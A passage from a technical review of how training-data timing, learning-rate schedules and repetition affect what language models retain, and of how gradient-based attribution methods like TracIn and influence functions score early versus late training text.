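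Bergsma and colleagues explain this by minimizer drift, in which the model moves to a different part of the loss surface after an update. Each batch has a fixed loss surface, which gives the loss on that batch for every setting of the parameters. The update at step t moves the parameters towards a nearby low point on that surface. By the end of the run, the parameters are somewhere else, where the nearest low point may lie in another direction. What remains of the old update may then fail to lower the batch's loss, or even raise it. Drift affects early updates most because the parameters still have far to move.

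To allow for drift, they multiply the coefficient by a power of the fraction of training already completed, t̂:

predicted curve = 1 − c(t̂)^p × t̂^m

They set p to 0.5 and let m vary. A larger m discounts early updates more heavily and for longer. The best m followed a power law in the tokens per parameter and τ. They fitted this law on 111-million-parameter models and then applied it to larger ones. The correlation between the predicted and measured curves was about 0.98 at 610 million parameters and 0.99 at 3.3 billion. With a single m for all runs, the correlation at 610 million parameters was only 0.84.

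In the linear-decay example above, the coefficient was slightly higher at 10% of training than at 90%, so an experimenter who relied on the coefficients alone would expect almost no true recency. With the correction, and m set to 2 for illustration, the predicted dip is about 70 times larger at 90% than at 10%, and the lowest point of the curve moves from 55% of the way through training to about 82%.

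Two 3.9-billion-parameter runs provide good evidence that something besides the coefficients affects what the model retains. The runs used the same data, batch size, learning rates and weight decay, so their coefficients were identical. One started from random parameters and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. In the run from random parameters, the curve matched the coefficients only near the end, while in the continued run it followed them closely from much earlier. Another pair of runs had different learning rates for the first 80% of training and the same ones for the last 20%. After a short transition, their curves agreed in that last stretch, so the earlier schedule had little effect on how the model retained late text.

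Minimizer drift is a less certain part of the account. Bergsma and colleagues derive it from a simplified model with a quadratic loss, and chose t̂^m because it fits the data. The formula predicts the shape of the curve but not its depth. The power law they fitted on linear decay still gave a correlation of 0.94 on cosine runs, and refitting it raised this to 0.98. The averaging derivation also applies to other optimizers that apply weight decay as a separate shrinkage, including a variant of Muon, but the tests of the prediction all used AdamW.

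### Moving code data through the run

Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether new data have more effect when they enter training at a low point of the curve. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, with 45 billion from a general text mixture without any GitHub code and 5 billion from a mixture that was 30% GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of the run, and then measured the loss on held-out text from the code-rich mixture.

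For all three schedules, the best position was the tenth of training where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and its best position was before the drop. Someone using the ordinary training loss to choose would probably have picked a later position, since the loss on new batches kept falling after the drop. In their presentation, Bergsma and colleagues report that the model best retained data it saw right before the cut. The coefficient falls by a factor of about 100 at that point, so text from the last 30% of the run barely affects the final parameters.

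When the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, the last tenth of training was the best position, although the curve turned upwards in the final steps. The settings of these runs imply a τ of about 0.10. Based on the coefficients alone, the best position would have been around 70% of the way through training, where they are almost four times as high as in the last tenth. Drift therefore matters well beyond the opening phase of a run.

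Concentrating the code-rich tokens in one tenth of the run gave a higher loss than spreading them evenly over the whole run, unless they were placed in the best tenth. Position also mattered for the text they displaced, since the loss on general text rose most when code-rich tokens replaced it at the curve's low point.

These experiments retrain the model, so they are stronger evidence about the effect of timing than the curve alone. But unlike a planted fact, 5 billion tokens of related text contain many examples that teach the same things, and they can lower held-out loss by teaching skills that transfer to new text.

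The curve is also less reliable for comparing schedules than for comparing positions within one schedule, because a deeper dip does not necessarily mean that the model learned more from the same data. Bergsma and colleagues took the 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished its 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 18 billion, 1.3 billion of which came from a mixture with extra mathematics. At all three peak learning rates they tried, placing those 1.3 billion tokens halfway through, near the low point of the curve, worked better than placing them at the end. But the highest rate produced both the deepest dip and the worst held-out loss on mathematics. They suspect that the model was memorising its training text without learning much that generalised.

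In an extreme case of late placement, Llama 3's developers experimented with ending training on problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million. That is about three steps, during which the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero, so the coefficients were also close to zero. They did not retrain the model to check this explanation, but with so few steps at such low learning rates, the last data probably had little effect.

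### Learning-rate decay and the order of data

Developers who want to place their best data late in training face the same conflict with a falling learning rate. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, sorting was much better than shuffling. Under standard decay the advantage shrank, because the best data arrived when the updates were smallest. They recovered the benefit by decaying the rate less and by averaging the last few checkpoints instead of decaying the rate. Combining the two methods raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random shuffling.

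The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller comparison. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score of the four configurations under warmup-stable-decay, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. Over the last tenth of a run, a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate averages only 11% of the peak, while a linear fall from the peak to the same final value averages 55%. The developers likewise suspect that the learning rate under the cosine schedule was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

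*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the interaction most thoroughly, with more than 250 runs. In its main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. The mathematical text either came at the end of this second phase or started earlier, mixed with web text. Starting earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the phase, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The data and the total amount of training were the same in both cases, so the difference in learning-rate schedule caused the reversal.

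Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, had already found that mixing general text into a later training stage could lower the loss on the target data, and that data order makes the most difference under schedules that hold the learning rate high and then lower it. When that decay starts also matters. In all 19 sets of runs in the 2026 experiments on joint schedules, the best result came from keeping the rate at its peak well after the mathematics or code had entered training, and lowering it only over the last 10–40% of the remaining time. The high rate lets the model learn more from the new data, and the final decay reduces the random error that individual batches introduce. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues attribute this benefit of decay to more even averaging coefficients, which make the final parameters an average over more updates.

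*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reproduces the reversal in a simplified mathematical model with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients. Some features occur in both the general and the target data, and others in only one. Under a constant learning rate, the best plan is to put all the target data last. If the rate decays strongly enough, the best plan can be to move gradually from general data, through a mixture, to target data alone. Because the model describes large streams of data whose examples reinforce one another, it predicts the direction in which a schedule shifts the best timing, but it doesn't predict how much of a single planted fact would survive.

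## What models keep of facts and passages seen early, midway and late

The direct way to find out how much of a planted fact survives is to show it to a model partway through pretraining and keep asking about it as training continues. Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with OLMo, whose developers had released its intermediate checkpoints, its optimizer states and the exact order of its training data. (This is a different group from the Chang and colleagues who built TrackStar.)

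### Fictional passages planted in OLMo

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* used 120 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-4 wrote about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Pretraining resumed from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the optimizer state and learning-rate schedule restored so that training continued much as it originally had. A third of the passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different wordings, and the rest appeared once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps, on the same text for all three checkpoints.

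Each passage came with 15 test sentences whose last few words the model had to supply. Five copied a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine several sentences. The score ℓ(q; θ) is the log-probability that the model gives to the missing words of test sentence q.

Because AdamW averages gradients over several steps, this score goes on rising for a while after the model sees a passage. Hoyeon Chang's group therefore took the highest score in the 50 steps after each showing as the peak, and defined two measures:

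effectivity = ℓ(q; θ_peak) − ℓ(q; θ_before)

retainability(t) = [ℓ(q; θ_peak+t) − ℓ(q; θ_first)] / [ℓ(q; θ_peak) − ℓ(q; θ_first)]

θ_before is the model just before that showing, and θ_first is the model just before the first one. In the second formula, the peak is the one after the last showing, and t counts the steps since then. If the log-probability was −10 at the start, −6 at the peak and −8 a thousand steps later, retainability is 0.5. Unlike retention, which is measured on the final model, retainability can be measured at any t.

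Effectivity was no higher at the later checkpoints than at the earliest, but it was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Retainability fell almost linearly with the logarithm of t. The slope, called the decay constant, is the share of the peak gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in steps. The constants for the larger model were as follows.

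| Passages and test sentences | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats, copied sentences | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical repeats, paraphrased sentences | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical repeats, combined sentences | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Reworded repeats, copied sentences | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded repeats, paraphrased sentences | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
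| Reworded repeats, combined sentences | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Between step 10 and step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the first row loses 52% of the gain, and the latest loses 40%. The latest checkpoint forgets more slowly in all three rows for identical repeats. The pattern is much weaker with reworded passages, and it reverses for the sentences that combine information.

The group also extended the fitted lines to estimate when retainability would reach zero. For copied sentences from identical passages, this takes about 100 billion further tokens at the first two checkpoints and about 390 billion at the third. They infer that a model can never build up a fact if its appearances are more than a certain interval apart, because the model loses each gain before the next appearance. This is a sensible explanation for why models know so little about obscure subjects, but the figures are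 very uncertain. The group followed the passages for only about 6 billion tokens after the last showing, so even the shortest estimate extends the line 16 times as far as the data reach.

The experiment also ended long before pretraining would have. It shows how fast a fact fades at each stage, but how much of an early fact the final model keeps also depends on all the later stages.

### Learning rate and batch size in the control experiment

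Hoyeon Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting at 1.5 trillion tokens to the learning rate, which had fallen from 0.000280 at the first checkpoint to 0.000101. To test this, they repeated the experiment with the same constant rate, about 0.000206, at all three checkpoints. The late checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly, and for copied sentences it forgot fastest.

However, they also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 to save computation. Another experiment in their appendix, which used the small batch but gave each checkpoint its own starting learning rate, makes the control harder to interpret. The table compares the decay constants for copied sentences from identical passages.

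| Setting | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 2,048, each checkpoint's own rate | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Batch of 128, same constant rate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Batch of 128, each checkpoint's own rate | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With the small batch, the late checkpoint had no advantage even at its own low rate, so equalising the rates can't be the whole reason the advantage disappeared. The best evidence for the learning-rate explanation is within the last column, where roughly doubling the rate raised the constant from 0.30 to 0.35. But in the first column, the higher rate went with slower forgetting. The two small-batch experiments also differ in that the group restored the optimizer state in one and reset it in the other. A lower learning rate probably does slow forgetting, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

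Batch size itself affects how quickly a model forgets. At the middle checkpoint, cutting the batch to a sixteenth of its size lowered the estimated point of complete forgetting from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that 37-fold difference arises because each batch contains fewer tokens. In steps, the estimate falls from about 25,000 to 11,000. Comparisons of forgetting across training runs therefore depend on whether it is measured in steps or tokens.

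### Do later checkpoints learn new facts less well?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, seem to contradict the finding that effectivity stays about the same. They also planted the fictional passages in OLMo checkpoints, and concluded that models late in pretraining acquire new knowledge less well and forget more of what they knew.

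Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a language model's parameters. Such a layer outputs a weighted sum of stored vectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m, with coefficients that depend on the input. Kim and colleagues average the size of each coefficient over many tokens and rescale the averages to add up to 1, which gives a share pᵢ for each vector. The entropy of a layer is

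H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and knowledge entropy is the sum over all layers. It is high when the model uses many stored vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few. The gradient for each vector is proportional to its coefficient, so a model that relies on fewer vectors also concentrates its updates on them. Kim and colleagues suspect that new facts then overwrite old ones more often.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining, but only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' plot for the 1-billion-parameter model, it stays between about 143.3 and 143.9. Its correlation with acquisition across checkpoints was 0.94, but anything else that changes steadily during pretraining, including the learning rate, would also correlate strongly with acquisition. Kim and colleagues therefore scaled up the parameters behind the final checkpoint's least active vectors. The altered model learned more and forgot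 less, which supports their explanation. But it still did worse than an unaltered checkpoint with similar entropy from the middle of training, and the same alteration could harm earlier checkpoints.

Effectivity is the jump just after the model sees a passage, whereas Kim and colleagues' acquisition score is the percentage improvement in log-probability between the start and end of about 1,600 further training steps. Their score therefore also counts whatever the model forgets during those steps, and it was negative for passages that the final checkpoint saw only once.

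Hoyeon Chang's group continued the original learning-rate schedule on the original kind of text, while Kim and colleagues started a new schedule on biomedical abstracts, with a warmup to 0.0004 followed by cosine decay. In the original run, the 1-billion-parameter model's rate had already dropped to 0.00023 by 1.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through, so the new schedule raised the last checkpoint's rate well above its recent level. Kim and colleagues also tried two other peak rates, and the acquisition scores depend heavily on the choice.

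| Peak learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

At the lowest learning rate, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one. Its log-probability at the end of training was also higher, so the difference isn't a quirk of using percentages. In Kim and colleagues' figures, the decline depends on the learning rate, although they describe it as consistent across settings.

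The studies also cover different parts of the run. Hoyeon Chang's group called the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens late. For the smaller model, that is about step 358,000 of 738,000, close to the second column of the table. Up to that point, Kim and colleagues' scores at 0.0004 hardly change either, from 25.2 to 24.8. For the larger model, 1.5 trillion tokens is about 64% of the way through. So the studies mostly agree where they overlap, and the decline Kim and colleagues found comes afterwards, when training restarts at a high rate.

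Learning-rate decay might explain why a finished model would react badly to a high rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that decay moves a model into a sharper region of the loss surface, where an update of a given size does more damage. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations and found that, at the same training loss, models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Because the experiments measured those abilities rather than memory of planted facts, they make this explanation of Kim and colleagues' results more plausible but don't test it.

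*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested nine learning rates on Gemma-3-1B, a finished model. The model learned more from recent news as the rate rose to 0.00003, but its score dropped sharply at 0.0003, the highest rate tested. A higher rate helps a model take in new facts only up to a point, and that point can be well below the rate used early in the model's original training.

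### Memorisation profiles in Pythia

Both OLMo experiments restart training from a checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues worked with the original Pythia runs instead, which meant they had to estimate how well a model would have predicted a text if it had never trained on it. They borrowed a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

τ̂(s, c) = [Ȳ_c(s) − Ȳ_{s−1}(s)] − [Ȳ_c(held out) − Ȳ_{s−1}(held out)]

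Ȳ_c(s) is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of the texts that the model saw at step s. The first bracket is the improvement on those texts since just before the model trained on them. The second is the improvement over the same period on texts it never trained on. If the first group improves by 40 and the second by 30, the estimate of memorisation is the difference, 10. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, which is reasonable when the data are in random order. The OLMo retainability measure has no comparison group, so it counts any general improvement on the test sentences as memory of the passage.

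The available Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 texts from each interval and treated them as if the model had seen them at the end of the interval. Their estimates of instantaneous memorisation therefore include up to 1,000 steps of forgetting. That could be a lot, because at the middle OLMo checkpoint, the fitted line for identical passages implies that more than half of the peak gain is gone after 500 steps.

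Their main result is that early texts had the stronger immediate effect but the last-seen texts had the stronger residual one. This is good evidence of true recency in a real pretraining run. For many earlier groups, the residual effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and it didn't last at all in the smallest, which had 70 million parameters. On average, it levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. A straight line like those fitted to OLMo would continue down to zero, so the levelling off is a further reason to distrust the extrapolated forgetting times, although the two studies used different texts and measures.

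Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both halves of the pattern. At a higher rate, the model learns more from each text but also overwrites more of what it learned before. They present this as a hypothesis, and they can't test it with their data because all the Pythia models used a cosine schedule, so the learning rate changed together with the position of the text. The model also had the fewest steps left to forget the last texts, which would favour them even at a constant rate.

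Their end point matters too, because they found this recency in models that still had a third of their training left. They stopped at step 95,000 of 143,000, when the models had finished their first pass through the data and the learning rate was still roughly a quarter to a third of its peak.

### Why the original Pythia test found no effect of order

Biderman and colleagues, who released the Pythia models in 2023, found that a text's position in the training data made little difference to whether the models memorised it. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised only if the model then produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread through the training run about as evenly as random events would be.

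Lesci and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods. Training on a text can considerably raise the log-likelihood a model assigns to it without making all 32 tokens the model's top predictions, so a test of exact reproduction misses most of the gains that could vary with position. Their appendix has some evidence for this. When they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly, they no longer detected most of the immediate memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model.

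Exact reproduction also counts sequences that a model would have completed correctly without training on them, such as a list of consecutive numbers, because it includes no comparison with untrained text to exclude them. These sequences are equally likely to appear anywhere in shuffled data, so they would make the distribution look more even than it is. The original result is therefore compatible with an effect of timing on log-likelihood. A test of planted facts that only checks for the right answer could miss such an effect in the same way.

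### Planting text in different quarters of a run

A stronger test is to insert the text at different times in separate runs and follow each run to its end. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with six models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other texts, with some examples appearing once and others up to 256 times. The inserted text appeared only in the first half of training for one model and only in the second half for another. For the other four, it appeared in a single quarter, different for each model.

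The model that saw the text in the first quarter of training had not memorised it by the end. The model that saw it in the last quarter memorised more than a model that saw it spread over the whole run. In measurements taken every 2,000 steps, memorisation of texts inserted 256 times rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

Wei and colleagues also trained a model on the same base text without the insertions. Comparing it with the others approximates the effect of removing a whole set of texts, because the runs are otherwise nearly identical. Their result is therefore the best available evidence for true recency. It confirms what Lesci and colleagues estimated in Pythia and extends it to models that had completed their learning-rate schedules. Wei and colleagues also measured how much of the early text the final model retained, which the 2024 OLMo experiments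 did not.

The models remembered late text best even though the learning rate was much lower by then. It followed a cosine schedule from 0.0004 down to 0.00004, so the average rate in the first quarter was about six times that in the last. The averaging coefficients discussed earlier imply the opposite result. With a weight decay of 0.1 and 48,000 steps, the timescale τ is 0.52, and an update in the middle of the first quarter keeps about three times the weight of one in the middle of the last (0.43 against 0.13, ignoring warmup). Shrinkage from weight decay therefore can't explain why the models forgot the early text. The result fits much better with Bergsma and colleagues' correction for minimizer drift, which discounts early updates heavily.

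The six runs show only the combined effect of position and learning rate, because Wei and colleagues trained one model for each window, all on the same schedule. A matching set with a constant learning rate would help to separate the two. The last-quarter and whole-run conditions also differ in spacing, because in the last-quarter run the same number of repeats falls within a quarter of the steps. Comparisons between the four quarters don't have this problem.

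### When a fact appears and when a model learned it

*LMEnt* (2025) trains a suite of models on Wikipedia text in which mentions of people, places and other entities are labelled. It follows naturally occurring facts, rather than injected ones, through saved checkpoints and records when a model first gets each one right. Models first got the largest share of facts right in the last training interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

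The text in the last interval may not have taught the models those facts. In the OLMo experiments, the log-probability of a fact rose a little each time the model saw it, and the model might answer correctly only after many such gains. If nine mentions bring a model close to the right answer and a tenth makes it answer correctly, the model appears to have learned the fact at the tenth. Decaying the learning rate can also improve a model's answers in general by reducing the random error in its parameters. To estimate the effect of the last interval, researchers would have to remove the relevant text from that interval and train again.

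### Repetition, wording and the training that follows

How quickly a model loses a planted fact depends on whether its repeats are identical or reworded, as well as on timing. In Hoyeon Chang and colleagues' experiment, identical repeats produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones, but the model also lost those gains faster. By 1,000 steps after the last showing, the two kinds of passage had reached a similar level. Testing only right after planting would therefore overstate the lasting advantage of identical repetition.

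The form of the question also matters. For identical passages, the decay constants were lowest for sentences that required the model to combine information, although the initial gain on these sentences was also the smallest. Wei and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on invented biographies. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the model was better at choosing the right personal detail after training on many rewordings of the biography than after training on exact copies. Exact copies worked better when the prompt included most of the biography.

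Spacing has a large effect too. Wei and colleagues trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts repeated the same number of times. Memorisation was weaker on nearly all tasks in the longer run, where the repeats were about five times as far apart. The longer run also has nearly five times as many steps and a different timescale τ, so the comparison does not isolate spacing, but it shows that the number of repeats is hard to interpret without the length of the run.

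How well a model retains a fact may depend more on the training that comes afterwards than on how the model learned it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned one fact and then ten others in sequence. This was done for each of 24 original facts. The training text for each fact was either a repeated statement or a set of varied examples. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly.

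| Training text for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 percentage points on average. Changing the text for the original fact made no clear difference, which agrees with the similar final levels in OLMo. These facts came one after another in dedicated training, so the percentages don't carry over to pretraining, where a planted fact competes with ordinary text. Still, the result means that two facts planted at the same step and learning rate can have very different chances of being retained if different training follows.

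In the same experiment, the model could still assign a fact's original statement a higher probability than it did before training, even after it could no longer answer questions about the fact. Whether an early fact counts as forgotten can therefore depend on the measure. Recording both the statement's log-probability and the model's answer can distinguish a fact that has left no measurable trace from one that the model still partly remembers but no longer produces.

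## Scoring examples with gradients at saved checkpoints

Questioning a model about planted passages shows what it retained, but an attribution method has to estimate how much each training text contributed. Most methods do this by comparing gradients, and many of these build on TracIn or influence functions. Timing affects the scores through several mechanisms, some of which favour late text and others early text. One might expect only a bias towards late text, because researchers often compute both TracIn and influence functions from the end of a run alone.

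### From the loss change of one step to TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived TracIn by dividing up the fall in loss over a training run. Suppose that each step trains on one example. The loss on a question then goes from L(q; θ_0) to L(q; θ_T) in T small changes, and each change belongs to the example used at that step. The ideal score of an example z adds up the changes at its own steps:

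ideal score = Σ [L(q; θ_{s−1}) − L(q; θ_s)], over the steps s that train on z

The ideal scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in loss.

Measuring these changes directly would require knowing the question before training starts, so TracIn estimates them from gradients. For a small step,

L(q; θ_s) ≈ L(q; θ_{s−1}) + ∇L(q; θ_{s−1}) · (θ_s − θ_{s−1})

and training with the raw gradient moves the parameters by −η_s ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1}). Substituting this movement gives

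TracIn(z, q) = Σ η_s ∇L(q; θ_{s−1}) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1}), over the same steps

With larger batches, each example gets credit for its own part of the batch's gradient, and η_s again includes division by the batch size. On a small network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. The gradient estimate is therefore accurate for individual steps, at least for a network of that size.

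The ideal score is a poor measure of how much an example contributes to the final model. Suppose a passage lowers the loss on a question by 2.0 at step 10,000, and later text raises it again by 1.8. The ideal score gives the passage 2.0 and spreads −1.8 over the later text. The scores correctly sum to 0.2, but the passage keeps full credit for a gain that has almost disappeared, because forgetting lowers only the scores of the later examples. Leaving out later training therefore over-credits early text in particular, since more training follows it. The ten-step example showed the same error.

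The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues were trained with a higher learning rate early on. If the gradients were equally large, TracIn would therefore score a passage from the first quarter of training about six times as high as one from the last quarter, although the final model had memorised only the late passage. The factor of six is a real difference in step size and belongs in the calculation, but the score is misleading because it ignores the training that followed the early passage.

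AdamW divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so if gradients double in size and stay there, its updates soon return to about their previous size. The product of the question's gradient and the actual update then doubles, while the product of two raw gradients quadruples. TracIn with raw gradients therefore gives too much credit to text from periods with large gradients, whenever those occur. Pruthi and colleagues advise changing the formula to match the optimizer. Akyürek and colleagues made this correction for Adafactor, an optimizer related to AdamW. Without it, their mean reciprocal rank fell by 7.2 points with checkpoints from pretraining and by 3.8 points, within the noise, with checkpoints from fine-tuning.

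### Identical texts at different steps

Step-by-step TracIn gives two identical copies of a text different scores when the model trains on them at different times. Under a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak, the learning rate 10% of the way through training is about eight times the rate at 90%. The second copy may also have a smaller gradient, because the model still remembers some of what it learned from the first. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that the two scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, even though their expected values are the same when the training order is random.

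Computing TracIn this way requires the parameters at every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore proposed TracInCP, which uses a few saved checkpoints c₁, …, c_k:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ η_i ∇L(q; θ_{c_i}) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_{c_i}), over all k checkpoints

Here η_i is the learning rate in the stretch of training before checkpoint c_i. The sum covers every checkpoint for every example, whether or not the model had trained on the example by then, so identical texts always get identical scores.

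The derivation assumes that the model trains on each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next. This is reasonable when training makes many passes over a small dataset and the developer saves a checkpoint after each pass. In single-pass pretraining, the model trains on each text between only one pair of consecutive checkpoints, so all but one of the terms in the text's sum describe training that never happened. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the score as approximating the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint, and this interpretation still applies to single-pass pretraining. It also allows TracInCP to score texts that were never in the training data.

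Influence functions are also insensitive to order, for a different reason. They start from a model at the lowest point of its training loss. Giving example z slightly more weight moves that lowest point by −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ_T) per unit of added weight, where H is the average curvature over the training data. The resulting fall in the question's loss is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q; θ_T)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ_T)

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means the example helps. The formula contains no training step, and H is an average that stays the same however one shuffles the data.

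Insensitivity to order is a fault only if the question depends on the order. Pruthi and colleagues call it an improvement in one sense, since another run would use another order. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise say that TracInCP comes closer than step-by-step TracIn to the expected score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* goes further for a sentence-classification task by summing scores from five evenly spaced checkpoints within each run, then averaging over 20 runs. That procedure suits estimating an effect averaged over orders, but an injection test concerns the effect of a passage at its own place in one run. Rege points out that work on trajectory-specific influence rejects the idea that attribution must ignore order.

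To retain the training order, a developer can record each text's gradient when the model trains on it. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) does this during the ordinary backward pass and stores the gradients in compressed form. In fine-tuning of small added matrices, it increased training time by 2.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The training texts' gradients are then available for comparison, but the gradient of a question that arises only after training still has to be computed at a saved checkpoint.

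### Saturation

TracInCP and influence functions give two copies of the same text the same score. They can still score a fact introduced early in training differently from one introduced late, because the gradients at each checkpoint depend on what the model had learned by then.

For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the size of this derivative falls from 0.5 to 0.01. If the derivatives for the training text and the question both shrink by this factor of 50, their product shrinks by a factor of 2,500. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the result a low-loss penalty. Gradient methods give low influence scores to examples the model predicts confidently, even if those examples were the reason for its confidence.

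A small gradient can be correct when it is measured at the step where the model trains on the example. If the model has already learned a fact, training on another passage about it changes the model little, so that passage should get little credit. Saturation biases the estimate when the gradient comes from a checkpoint saved after the model learned the fact from the passage being scored.

The direction of that bias depends on the checkpoint. At the end of training, the model has usually retained a late fact better than an early one, so the late fact has smaller gradients. A score from the final checkpoint then favours the early fact, which the model has mostly forgotten. Halfway through training, the model may have already learned the early fact, leaving it with small gradients, while the late fact has not yet appeared in training and still has large ones. A score from that checkpoint favours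 the late fact. A sum over checkpoints from the whole run includes many like this, because the model has not learned the late fact for most of the run.

### Facts learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Akyürek and colleagues tested saturation by separating facts that mT5 learned in fine-tuning from facts it learned in pretraining. They computed TracIn for both groups, once with pretraining checkpoints and once with fine-tuning ones. Their version omits the learning-rate weights and divides every gradient by its length. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks on the real facts of FTRACE-TREX.

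| Facts | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in fine-tuning | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned in pretraining | 54.5 | 64.2 |

If saturation were the main problem, checkpoints from before the model learned a fact should work best. The first row is consistent with this. The pretraining checkpoints were saved before mT5 had trained on any of the benchmark's examples, yet they ranked the true sources 14 points better than the fine-tuning checkpoints did. Because they could not reflect the effect of those examples, their advantage came from a better comparison of the question with the candidate texts.

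The second row contradicts the prediction. mT5 had already learned these facts when fine-tuning began, but the fine-tuning checkpoints scored about 10 points higher than the pretraining ones. Akyürek and colleagues warn about unequal numbers of source examples, but their warning applies to comparisons between the rows. Within a row, the facts and their sources are the same, so unequal numbers can't explain the reversal. Saturation probably contributes to the first row's result, but the table as a whole is not good evidence that saturation is the main cause of TracIn's failures on real facts.

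The appendix also scores the checkpoints one at a time, for facts learned in fine-tuning.

| Checkpoints used | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First (step 5,100 in pretraining, 5,000 in fine-tuning) | 54.8 | 49.1 |
| Second (step 10,200 or 10,000) | 63.0 | 47.3 |
| Third (step 15,300 or 30,000) | 60.3 | 48.7 |
| All three | 62.4 | 48.6 |

In pretraining, the first checkpoint was clearly the worst, and the second alone did as well as all three together. In fine-tuning, the differences were smaller than the spread between repeated samples of questions. Adding more checkpoints therefore doesn't reliably help in this setting. The share of true sources among the top ten results was 5.4 points higher with the best single checkpoint than with all three together in pretraining, but 7.0 points lower in fine-tuning.

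### Which checkpoints count most

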